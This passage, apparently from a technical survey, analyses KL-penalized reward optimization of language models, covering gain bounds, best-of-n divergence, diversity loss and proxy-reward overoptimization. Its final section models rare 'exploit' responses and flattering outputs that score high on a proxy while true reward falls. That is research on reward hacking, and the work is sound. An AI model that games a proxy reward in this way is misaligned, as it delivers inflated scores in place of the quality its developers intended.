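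The σ in Mroueh's bound is sometimes larger than the ordinary standard deviation. This pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, and using that in σ√(2K) gives 0.30 at 0.51 nats, less than the true gain of 0.40. The smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.43. With that value, the bound is also 0.43 at 0.51 nats, and it equals the true gain when the success rate reaches 90%. If a reward's scores lie within a known range, half the width of the range is a valid σ. Mroueh notes that this doesn't help with most learned reward models, because their final layer can output any number.

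### Rewards with a long upper tail

Now suppose that rewards start at zero and have an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a share e^(−t) of base responses scores above t. High scores are much more common here than under a bell curve. Tilting gives another exponential distribution, with mean λ/(λ − 1). A gain of g over the base average then costs

K = g − log(1 + g).

The logarithm soon becomes small relative to g, so the gain grows almost in proportion to K. A gain of 4 requires 2.4 nats, and a gain of 10 requires 7.6. For tails of this kind, Mroueh proves the bound σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how slowly the tail falls off. With σ = c = 1, the bound at 2 nats is 4, while the exact gain is 3.5.

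The next table compares the three rewards, with each gain measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base model.

| K (nats) | Pass/fail, 10% base success | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 |

The gains are similar at half a nat but very different at 8 nats, so measurements at small K are a poor guide to the gains at larger K.

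The tail also determines which penalty weights λ give the penalized objective a maximum. With the exponential reward, the average of exp(r/λ) is infinite when λ is 1 or less, so the objective has no maximum and moving further from the base always improves it. If the tail falls off only as a power of the reward, the objective has no maximum for any λ, and a model can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence.

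A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its reward can't rise above the highest score among them. Reaching that limit may take a large divergence. If the best response has 100 tokens and the base model gives each token a probability of about 37%, a model that always writes that response diverges from the base by about 100 nats. An exponential curve could therefore still describe the rewards over the whole range that training explores.

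### Two exact formulas for the gain

Mroueh's bound holds for every model but is usually not exact. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive two exact formulas for the gain of the tilted distribution, without assuming anything about the shape of the reward.

The first formula starts from the fact that r(y) = λ log[πλ(y)/π0(y)] + F(λ) for every response. Averaging this over the tilted distribution gives F(λ) + λK. Averaging it over the base model gives F(λ) − λK′, where K′ is the divergence in the other direction, the average of log(π0/πλ) over base responses. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves

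gain = λ(K + K′).

In the three-response example at λ = 1.44, K and K′ are both 0.173 nats. They total 0.347 nats after rounding, so the gain is 1.44 × 0.347 = 0.5. The two divergences are also equal for a Gaussian reward, which makes the gain 2λK. For the pass/fail reward at 99% success, K is 2.22 nats and K′ is 3.82, so most of the gain comes from the K′ term.

This formula can't predict anything before training, because both divergences involve the tuned model. The other formula removes that obstacle. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z be the factor by which tilting changes a response's probability. Its average over the base model is 1, and the tilted model's average reward equals the base model's average of w × r. Therefore

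gain = Eπ0[w r] − Eπ0[w] Eπ0[r] = Covπ0(r, w),

the covariance of the reward and the weight under the base model. In the three-response example, the weights of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 2. The base average of w × r is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 4 = 1.25, and subtracting the base reward of 0.75 again gives 0.5.

The covariance depends only on averages over base responses, so developers can estimate it without training a model. They sample responses from the base model, score them, compute the weights for a chosen λ, and take the covariance. The same samples give K, which equals the tilted average reward divided by λ, minus log Z. Repeating the calculation for other values of λ traces the whole frontier from a single set of scored responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a summarization task and a safety task with 10,000 responses per prompt. Their estimates usually settled within 1,000 responses,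 but more slowly when λ was small. Replacing r with a second score in the covariance gives the change in that score, which is useful when the optimized reward is wrong.

### How many base samples are enough

As λ shrinks, estimates from n samples level off even if the true frontier keeps rising, because reweighting can at most put all the weight on one sample. The estimated divergence therefore can't exceed log n, which is about 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, and the estimated reward can't exceed the best score in the sample.

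*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that about e^K samples are necessary and sufficient when the log-ratio is usually close to K, as it often is in large systems. A typical response from the tuned model is then about e^K times as probable under that model as under the base. A set of far fewer than e^K base samples probably misses the responses that should carry most of the weight, while a set of far more contains enough of them for the reweighted averages to be accurate. Imitating the tuned model by picking base samples in proportion to their weights also takes about e^K samples.

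One of their examples concerns repeated coin flips. In a text version, suppose the base model chooses between two equally likely words at 100 places, and the tuned model picks the first word 90% of the time. The divergence is 36.8 nats, so imitation takes about 10^16 base samples. The traditional calculation, based on when the variance of the estimate becomes small, would require 3 × 10^21. For some rewards, the variance can't be used to estimate the sample size. With the exponential reward, the weights have infinite variance whenever λ is 2 or less, although K is finite for every λ above 1. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes the same problem in rare-event estimation and explains that K is less sensitive to very large weights because it averages their logarithms.

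The e^K rule depends on log-ratios staying close to their average. For a Gaussian reward, the log-ratios have a standard deviation of √(2K) under the tuned model. At 8 nats the rule suggests 3,000 samples, but the standard deviation is 4 nats, and 16% of the tuned model's responses have log-ratios above 12. Covering those responses as well takes more than 160,000 samples. The rule gives a reasonable exponent here, but the number of samples could be wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

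The rule fails completely when a few extreme log-ratios dominate the average. Suppose a tuned model behaves exactly like its base 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular text whose base probability is e^(−1000). Its divergence K is about 9.9 nats, so the rule gives 21,000 samples. But a single base sample is a good imitation 99% of the time, and no feasible number would reproduce the other 1%. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that in cases like this, as the problem grows, the estimate converges if and only if the probability ratio at a draw from the target distribution, divided by the number of samples, tends to zero. Their condition depends on typical log-ratios, whereas K is the mean, which rare extremes can pull far above the typical value. They also prove that n samples suffice for any distribution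 if log n grows much faster than K.

### The divergence of best-of-n

To find how far best-of-n moves a model, rank each response by u, the share of base responses that score below it. If no two responses tie, the ranks of base responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating shows that best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by nu^(n−1). The log-ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. Over the selected responses, log u averages −1/n, so

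K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. The average rank of the selected response is n/(n + 1), so best-of-16 beats a fresh base sample 94% of the time.

The formula is exact only when rewards are spread continuously, as if no single response had positive probability. In a real model, each response occupies a small interval of ranks. Treating all ranks in that interval as one response discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence, so the formula is in general only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues proved this for responses with distinct scores, and Mroueh extended the proof to responses that share a score.

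Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is about 0.0005 nats. The error becomes large once n is well above 1/ε, where ε is the probability of the best response, because further draws mostly produce that response again. Beirami and colleagues therefore propose an estimator that uses the base probability of the selected response and never exceeds the formula.

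Using the formula where it doesn't apply can make best-of-n look worse than it is. With a pass/fail reward and 10% base success, best-of-16 succeeds 81% of the time. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps the correct responses in their original proportions, as tilting does, so it lies exactly on the frontier, at 1.42 nats. A developer who trusted the formula would plot it at 1.84 nats, where the best possible success rate is 92%, and wrongly conclude that best-of-16 uses more divergence than it needs to.

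### How close best-of-n comes to the frontier

For a Gaussian reward, best-of-n falls a little short.

| n | K (nats) | Best possible gain at this K | Gain of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

The tilted distribution would reach the 1.77σ of best-of-16 at 1.56 nats, so best-of-16 spends about 0.28 nats more than it needs to.

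The shortfall is greater for the exponential reward. Best-of-16 gains 2.4, while the best possible gain at the same divergence is 3.3. Best-of-1,000 gains 6.5 out of a possible 8.1. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of n. Tilting also uses the size of the scores, so it can raise the probability of a response with an exceptionally high score by far more.

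Best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by nu^(n−1), and tilting multiplies it by exp(r/λ)/Z, so the two methods agree exactly only if r is λ(n − 1) log u plus a constant. Such a reward has a maximum, and responses' shortfalls from it are exponentially distributed. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, for rewards without ties, no other distribution gives exact agreement.

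Agreement between best-of-n and the optimal model is much easier to obtain in the limit of long responses. Yang and colleagues prove it under two assumptions. The base model is memoryless, meaning it draws every token from the same distribution regardless of earlier tokens, and the reward is a sum of per-token scores. They let the optimal model diverge from the base model by up to δ nats per token and let best-of-n draw n = e^(mδ) responses, where m is the length of the response.

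Under these assumptions, the reward depends only on how often each token appears. The probability that the base model generates a response with particular token frequencies shrinks like e^(−mD), where D is the KL divergence of those frequencies from the base token distribution. Among e^(mδ) draws, frequencies with D below δ are likely to appear and those with D above δ are not. Best-of-n picks the highest-reward frequencies within δ nats of the base, which are also the average frequencies of the optimal model, so the two methods have the same reward per token in the limit. A model with nearly optimal reward must be close to the optimal model, which is the tilted distribution, so the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero.

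That result allows large differences between whole responses, since the total divergence can increase with length as long as it grows more slowly. It also needs an enormous number of draws. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens takes e^10, or about 22,000 draws, and one of 1,000 tokens takes e^100. Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded rewards, but it can be too loose to use. With the pass/fail reward and a budget large enough for 90% success, it shows only that the divergence between the two methods is at most about 180 nats.

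Small numerical tests are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested best-of-n on random base distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, its divergence from the optimal model stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. On real language models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n was close to their estimated frontier, while PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it.

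The memoryless assumption is the less realistic of the two, because a language model's next token depends heavily on the preceding text. In October 2026, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* replaced this assumption with a Markov model, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, and proved the same limit. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, each depending on a short stretch of text. This allows a penalty for repeated words, but not a check of whether the final answer to a long calculation is correct, or a reward model that reads the whole response before giving a single score.

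## Theory of diversity: what is lost as the penalty weakens

Neither average reward nor K alone measures how much variety a model has lost. An identity connects K to entropy.

### How entropy depends on K

K is the average of log π(y) − log π0(y) over the new model's responses. The first term averages to minus the entropy, H. The average of −log π0(y) is the cross-entropy, C, which measures how improbable the new model's responses are under the base model. Therefore

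H = C − K.

The penalty −λK equals λH − λC. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes it as a bonus for varied output plus a bonus for text that is likely under the base model.

If the base model chooses evenly among N responses, C is always log N, and each nat of KL divergence removes exactly one nat of entropy. The effective number of responses, e^H, is the number of equally likely responses that would have the same entropy. A divergence of 2 nats reduces this number to e^(−2), or about 13.5%, of its original value, so if it starts at 1,000, it falls to about 135.

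Moving away from the base model can increase diversity when the base distribution is uneven. Suppose the base gives one wrong stock answer 90% of the time and divides the other 10% evenly among 100 correct answers. Its entropy is 0.79 nats, or 2.2 effective responses. Dropping the wrong answer takes 2.3 nats of divergence and leaves 100 equally likely responses. If the base instead chose evenly among 1,000 responses, the same divergence would reduce the effective number to 100.

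Differentiating H = C − K along the tilted distributions, with b = 1/λ, shows when entropy rises:

dH/db = −Cov(r, log π0) − b·Var(r).

At the base model, b is zero, so only the covariance matters. Entropy initially rises if higher-reward responses tend to be less probable under the base. This happens in the three-response example, where entropy rises from 1.04 nats to 1.09 at λ = 2.9, returns to 1.04 at λ = 1.44, and then falls to zero.

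Entropy over whole texts can also miss the variety that people care about, because every paraphrase counts as a different response. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, sort responses into categories and split K into the divergence between categories and the average divergence within them. If the reward depends only on the category, the optimum leaves the distribution of wordings within each category unchanged. Suppose a base model expresses two opinions equally often and has 100 nats of entropy, nearly all of it from wording. Dropping one opinion requires a divergence of only 0.69 nats and lowers text entropy by less than 1%, even though it removes half of the opinions.

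### The ratio law

Dividing the tilted probability of one response by that of another cancels the normalizing constant:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ).

In the optimal policy, the odds between two responses are their base odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward gap divided by λ. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 at λ = 0.05, by about 22,000 at λ = 0.01, and by about 10^43 at λ = 0.001. The last value of λ is a common setting, according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025).

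A slight majority among labelers can therefore become near-unanimity in the model. If 55% of people prefer one opinion to another, the Bradley–Terry model scores the preferred opinion 0.20 higher. If the base model expresses both equally often, the tuned model would give the majority opinion 55% of the time at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.05. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) raises this concern about preference data pooled from many users.

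As in the pass/fail case, responses with equal rewards keep their base odds however small λ is. When the rarer of two responses has the higher reward, they become equally likely at

λ = reward gap / log of the base odds against the rarer response.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two good responses. One had a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a base log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch in preference at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the preference did switch between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

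For long texts, the crossover can require a very small λ. If one response is less probable than another by 0.1 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the base odds against it are e^100 to 1. If its reward is higher by 1, it becomes the more likely of the two only when λ is below 0.01.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ask whether a perfectly trained model would be diverse. They call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability, and show that the tilted distribution often is not multimodal. When rewards vary and λ is small, almost all the probability goes to the highest-reward responses. When every correct answer earns the same reward, a correct answer that is rare in the base model stays rare relative to common correct answers at every λ. They conclude that optimizing this objective correctly naturally leads to diversity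 collapse.

The argument is convincing when rewards vary, because the optimum then discards variety that the base model had. When rewards are equal, "collapse" is misleading, because the optimum keeps all of the base model's variety among correct answers and only fails to add more. This can explain why training doesn't make rare solutions common, but not why a tuned model would produce fewer kinds of correct solution than its base.

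*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the KL penalty prevents collapse because every response the base model can write keeps a positive probability. The mathematics is right, but a response with odds of 1 to 10^43 will never appear in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest language-model experiment suggests that the target distribution doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer with a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. By the ratio law, the base model's odds between the two answers should therefore have been preserved. But at penalties from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model. Runs that settled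 on 2 moved away from the optimum, so something in the training process must have caused their collapse.

One possible cause is that a real model may be unable to represent the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and succeeds if the last token matches the first. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third can't depend directly on the first. The base model restricted to the nine correct sequences has an entropy of 2.0 nats. Gradient ascent at λ = 0.2 instead puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at λ = 0.1 it puts 97% on one of them.

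The restriction explains the fall to three sequences, but not to one. A model that picks a first token at random and copies it twice obeys the restriction and is always correct. With suitable probabilities for the first token, it is also closer to the base than a model that always writes the same sequence, so it has a higher penalized reward at every λ. But gradient ascent did not find this model. The same work reports that even an unrestricted model collapsed at small λ, and that starting from the solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the problem.

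Another difficulty is that the penalty acts only on outputs sampled from the current model, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, points out. Once a kind of image stops appearing, training receives no signal that would bring it back.

### Reversing the KL divergence

A sufficiently flexible model can match its target under either direction of the KL divergence, though the direction is a common explanation for collapse. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks settles on one peak if we average the log-ratio over the curve's own samples, and spreads across both if we average over the target's samples. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this happens because a bell curve can't have two peaks.

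Reversing the penalty, so that it averages over the base model's responses, changes the target itself. The optimum becomes

π(y) = λπ0(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards still keep their base odds. As λ shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, and the probability again concentrates there. It does so much more slowly, as the odds between two responses with equal base probabilities and a reward gap of 0.1 show.

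| λ | Odds with the usual penalty | Odds with the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 10^43 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues are right that reversing the penalty isn't a cure, but at small λ it can determine whether a response is rare or never appears. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to preserve diversity.

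*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* recommends using the reversed divergence differently, to measure how well the model covers the base model's correct answers and to train on that measure directly. In the three-token example, the best model by this measure keeps much more variety but is correct only 39% of the time, barely above the base model's 35%. When a model can't represent the ideal distribution, it may have to give up accuracy to keep variety.

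### Choosing a more varied target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good responses and picks as an anchor, z, the good response with the highest base probability. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + λ[log π0(z) − log π0(y)].

The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the base model's preference, so all good responses have the same probability at the optimum. The bonus is small at typical penalties. At λ = 0.01, a response 15 times rarer than the anchor gets 0.027 points.

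With this change, many runs of the integer task gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. The gains on harder tasks were smaller. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 3.9 distinct kinds of answer after ordinary training, 4.1 with MARA, and 4.6 with MARA and the reversed penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. The answers were no more diverse when measured by similarity in meaning. In two molecular design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average, but about the same number of structurally distinct groups.

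Developers would also not want MARA's exact target, which gives every passing text equal probability. If a program checks only the final answer, random token strings followed by the right answer pass too, and they far outnumber the sensible solutions. A model that matched the target would therefore produce mostly gibberish. Training avoids this only because it boosts responses that the model samples, and the model rarely samples gibberish.

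*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximizing average reward, an effect the KL penalty only counteracts. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the response's current probability, which makes probabilities proportional to reward when there is no penalty. A response scoring 0.9 would then be 90% as likely as one scoring 1. But a thousand responses scoring 0.1 would together be 100 times as likely as a single response scoring 1, so this target suits problems where poor responses earn almost nothing.

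Dierking and colleagues let developers specify how often each perspective should appear, then maximize penalized reward while staying close to those shares. They prove that the optimum changes only the shares and leaves the tilted distribution within each perspective unchanged. This protects the chosen kind of variety without rewarding strange text for being rare, but someone has to choose the perspectives and their shares.

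### Does diversity disappear suddenly?

In statistical physics, a phase transition occurs at a temperature where the free energy stops being a smooth function of temperature. For example, the energy of ice jumps when it melts, and a magnet's magnetization falls to zero at a high enough temperature and stays there as the magnet gets hotter. Here, λ corresponds to temperature and negative reward corresponds to energy.

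A fixed base model with finitely many responses has no phase transition at any positive λ. The normalizing constant Z is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so its logarithm is smooth, and so are K, average reward and entropy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that log Z is infinitely differentiable for any bounded reward. Similarly, sharp transitions in physics normally appear only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

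A smooth change can still be fast. In GX-Chen and colleagues' two-response simulation, the rarer response's share of the pair rises gradually under the ratio law, from 44% at λ = 0.15 to 65% at λ = 0.10. But if the base odds against a response are e^100 to 1 and its reward advantage is 1, its share rises from 10% to 90% as λ falls by about 4%, from 0.0102 to 0.0098. Someone who tried only λ = 0.02 and λ = 0.005 would see a complete reversal.

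Variety can also run out near a predictable point. Suppose N responses are equally likely and their rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The earlier formula for K gives H = log N − σ²/(2λ²), which reaches zero at

λ = σ/√(2 log N).

For a million responses, this threshold is 0.19σ. When the penalty is below it, a few of the best responses hold most of the probability. Physicists call this model the random energy model. It has a true phase transition when log N and σ² grow together without limit. For finite N, the change is smooth and occurs near the same threshold.

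Rate-distortion theory has true transitions even in small problems, because the default distribution can change. One example is the switch from specialist actions to the compromise in Genewein and Braun's two-task problem. As λ rises past the critical temperature of 0.555, the rate drops from 0.28 nats to zero and the average reward drops from 0.86 to 0.70. The free energy has a kink at that temperature because it is the larger of two smooth curves that cross there.

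In other problems, the rate falls continuously to zero at a critical temperature. Suppose the numbers users want follow a Gaussian distribution with variance s², and the reward is minus the squared error. The optimal rate is then ½ log(2s²/λ) for λ below 2s² and zero above it. Above that temperature, the best policy gives every user the average. With a fixed Gaussian default of positive variance, responses would depend at least slightly on the user at every λ.

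Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write that reward training can cause seemingly sudden changes when the reward gap or λ crosses a threshold. Their threshold is the crossover in the ratio law, where a rare response becomes more likely than a common one. The formula is continuous there, so the change only looks sudden. How sudden it looks depends on the base odds and on how finely a developer varies λ.

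Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in two tasks, one with 8 possible states and one with 12. They used a correlation to measure how well assigning each state a single height explains the direction of movement between states. They call this correlation an order parameter, the term physicists use for a quantity such as magnetization. When λ is small and rewards depend only on the destination, their formula for it is 1/√(1 + θλ²), where θ is a constant of the base model. It rises smoothly toward 1 as λ falls, with no critical temperature, and they describe the change in behavior as continuous.

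In their formula, as λ becomes much smaller than the gap between the best and second-best rewards, entropy approaches the base model's entropy among the options tied for best, and the excess above that floor shrinks roughly as exp(−gap/λ)/λ. With one best option and one runner-up that are equally common in the base model, entropy is 0.58 nats when λ equals the gap, 0.37 at half the gap and 0.04 at a fifth of it. The measured entropies followed the predicted curve at small λ after Song and Zhu fitted its amplitude and estimated that the penalty was effectively about three times its nominal value because training stopped short of the optimum.

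## Theory of proxy error: when more optimization lowers the true reward

When developers optimize the proxy r̂ instead of the true reward r, the earlier formulas for reward and divergence describe the proxy reward. As λ falls, the true reward may rise, fall, or rise and then fall.

### Where the true reward peaks

Write b = 1/λ, as before. When b increases, the probability of a response y changes at the rate

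dπλ(y)/db = πλ(y) (r̂(y) − E[r̂]),

so a response gains probability if its proxy score is above the model's current average and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying both sides by r(y) and summing over responses gives

dE[r]/db = Cov(r, r̂),

where the covariance is over the responses of the current model, not the base model. The divergence still grows at the rate b·Var(r̂), so

dE[r]/dK = λ × Cov(r, r̂)/Var(r̂).

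The fraction is a regression slope, the average change in true reward per additional point of proxy reward. With a perfect proxy the slope is 1, and each nat adds λ points of reward, as in the earlier result. Overoptimization begins when the slope turns negative, so true reward peaks at the budget K* where the covariance is zero.

The proxy reward is the true reward plus the proxy error, so their slopes with respect to the proxy reward always add up to 1. The true reward therefore falls once the error rises by more than a point for each extra point of proxy reward.

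In the earlier three-response example, where the proxy overrates the flattering response C, the slope is 0.27 in the base model and falls to zero at λ = 0.78. There, the divergence is 0.50 nats and the average true reward is 0.47. Beyond that point, probability moves mostly from B to C, and the average true reward declines to 0.40.

### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose that, under the base model, the true reward and the proxy error are independent and Gaussian, with variances σ² and τ². Since exp(r̂/λ) is exp(r/λ) times exp(error/λ), tilting by the proxy tilts the two quantities separately. The true reward rises by σ²/λ, exactly as it would with a perfect proxy at the same λ. The average error also rises, by τ²/λ, and this uses up divergence. The total is K = (σ² + τ²)/(2λ²), and therefore

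true gain = σ²√(2K/(σ² + τ²)).

This is the gain from a perfect proxy, σ√(2K), multiplied by the correlation between the two rewards in the base model. If the error varies as much as the true reward, the correlation is 0.71. At 8 nats, the true reward then rises by 2.8 standard deviations instead of 4. Reaching 4 takes 16 nats, but the true reward never falls as K increases.

The separation doesn't require a normal distribution. Whenever the error is independent of the true reward and the tilted distribution exists, the true reward at a given λ is the same as it would be with a perfect proxy, and the error only increases the divergence. Such error therefore can't make the true reward of the exact optimum fall as λ falls.

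Averaging several proxies reduces the noise. With four proxies whose errors are independent, the correlation in this example rises from 0.71 to 0.89. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward from optimizing the average of n independently trained proxies approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n as n grows. That limit is the true reward from optimizing the proxies' long-run average, so averaging does not remove mistakes that all the proxies share.

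Gaussian errors that depend on the true reward still don't produce a peak. If their covariance with the true reward is c, the true gain is (σ² + c)/λ. As λ decreases, this gain rises without limit if c is above −σ² and falls from the start if c is below −σ². There is no peak because tilting shifts the means of jointly Gaussian variables without changing their covariances. A peak requires the relationship between the two rewards to change at higher scores.

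A curved relationship is enough. Suppose that responses with a proxy score z standard deviations above the base average have an average true reward of az − cz², with a and c positive. For a Gaussian proxy,

true gain = a√(2K) − 2cK,

which peaks at K* = a²/(8c²). Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same shape to their best-of-n measurements.

### Rare exploits

A proxy can also be accurate for nearly all responses and badly wrong for a few. Suppose 90% of base responses are ordinary, with proxy and true rewards of 0, and 9.9% are good, with both rewards equal to 1. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

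| λ | K (nats) | Ordinary / good / exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 90% / 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 76% / 23% / 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 53% / 43% / 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 1.2 | 31% / 59% / 10% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 10% / 58% / 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 2% / 39% / 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0% / 0.4% / 99.6% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

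The true reward starts at 0.098, peaks at about 0.485 near λ = 0.35, and falls back to its starting value by 3.2 nats. At the peak, good responses and exploits gain probability at the same rate, and beyond it exploits gain faster.

Testing this proxy on base responses would give little warning. It scores 99.9% of them exactly right, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.95. If the error were independent Gaussian noise, that correlation would reduce the gain by only 5% at any divergence.

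Making the exploits much rarer helps less than one might expect. If they make up one response in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average true reward peaks at 2.2 nats instead of 1.2 and drops to zero at 7.4 nats instead of 3.6. The height of the peak improves much more, to 0.97, because the model can give up nearly all its ordinary responses before exploits become common. Each fixed increase in 1/λ multiplies the odds of an exploit by the same factor, so a fairly small increase offsets a thousandfold difference in rarity.

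### Limits on the damage

If the error for every response lies in an interval of width M, then the average error of any tuned model differs from the base model's by at most

M√(K/2).

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives this bound from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the probability of any set of responses to √(K/2). The earlier bound on reward gains, σ√(2K), gives the same result if we replace the reward with the error and σ with M/2.

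For a Gaussian proxy with standard deviation s, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least (s − M/2)√(2K), so the true reward is sure to rise if M, the range of the errors, is less than 2s. In the exploit example, where the errors range from 0 to 3, the bound is much too loose to be useful. At the peak, it allows the average error to rise by 2.3 points, while the actual rise is 0.3. Above 2 nats, the bound on this rise is larger than M, which the rise cannot exceed anyway.

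A larger divergence also needn't mean a larger error, because the error depends on which outputs gain probability. In an example from Wahi, three outputs are equally likely and equally good, but the proxy overrates the second by one point. Moving the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a divergence of 0.28 nats and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Moving them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the error to 0.40.

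A limit in the other direction, on how small the average error can be, comes from comparing free energies. The proxy-tuned model attains the free energy of the proxy reward exactly. If we score the same model with the true reward, it can't exceed the free energy of the true reward. The two scores have the same KL penalty, so they differ only by the model's average error, and therefore

average error ≥ F_proxy(λ) − F_true(λ).

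Mroueh proves an equivalent inequality and uses it to carry the √K bound over from the proxy to the true reward. With σ for the proxy's spread, the result is

true gain ≤ σ√(2K) − δK′,

where K′ is the divergence of a model optimized for the true reward at the same λ. Mroueh presents this as an explanation of the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. But the δK′ term comes from an assumption that the proxy's overestimate, measured by this difference in free energies, grows at least in proportion to K′. The decline is mostly built into that assumption. Without it, the inequality can be very weak. In the exploit example at λ = 0.2, it shows that the average error is at least 0.18, and the actual average is 1.76.

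Mroueh's result for best-of-n assumes instead that no response has an error larger than ε in either direction. For best-of-16, the change in average error is then at most 1.56ε. With a Gaussian proxy, the true reward rises by at least 1.77s − 1.56ε, which is positive if ε is below about 1.1s. This guarantee requires a limit on the error of every response the model could write, including responses that nobody has labeled.

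Even unlimited preference data can't always provide such a limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider labelers who compare refusals only with other refusals and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Adding M to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting M from the score of every refusal changes none of the predicted choices, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still have an arbitrarily large error. If M is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, this offset multiplies the odds of a helpful answer over a refusal by about 22,000.

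### Does the damage grow exponentially?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the true reward at the same λ. It can be written as

loss = −Cov(r, exp(error/λ)) / E[exp(error/λ)],

with both averages taken over a model optimized for the true reward. They conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

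This describes the worst case better than the typical one, because the exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. When the error is independent of the true reward, the covariance and the loss are both zero, however large the errors are. Independent error still increases the divergence, which a comparison at equal λ leaves out. For jointly Gaussian rewards, the loss is −c/λ, so it grows only linearly in 1/λ.

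In the exploit example, the loss is 0.007 at λ = 1, 0.05 at 0.5, 0.17 at 0.35, 1.14 at 0.2 and 1.99 at 0.1. It grows roughly exponentially while exploits are rare, then levels off near 2, the full range of the true reward.

The same work bounds the loss above by the product of a constant, the standard deviation of the true reward, and the root-mean-square error on base responses. In what the work calls the worst case, the constant can be as large as exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute value of either reward. With this constant, the bound in the exploit example at λ = 0.2 is about 70 million points. A small average error on base responses is therefore reassuring only when λ is not much smaller than the rewards.

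### One turning point or several

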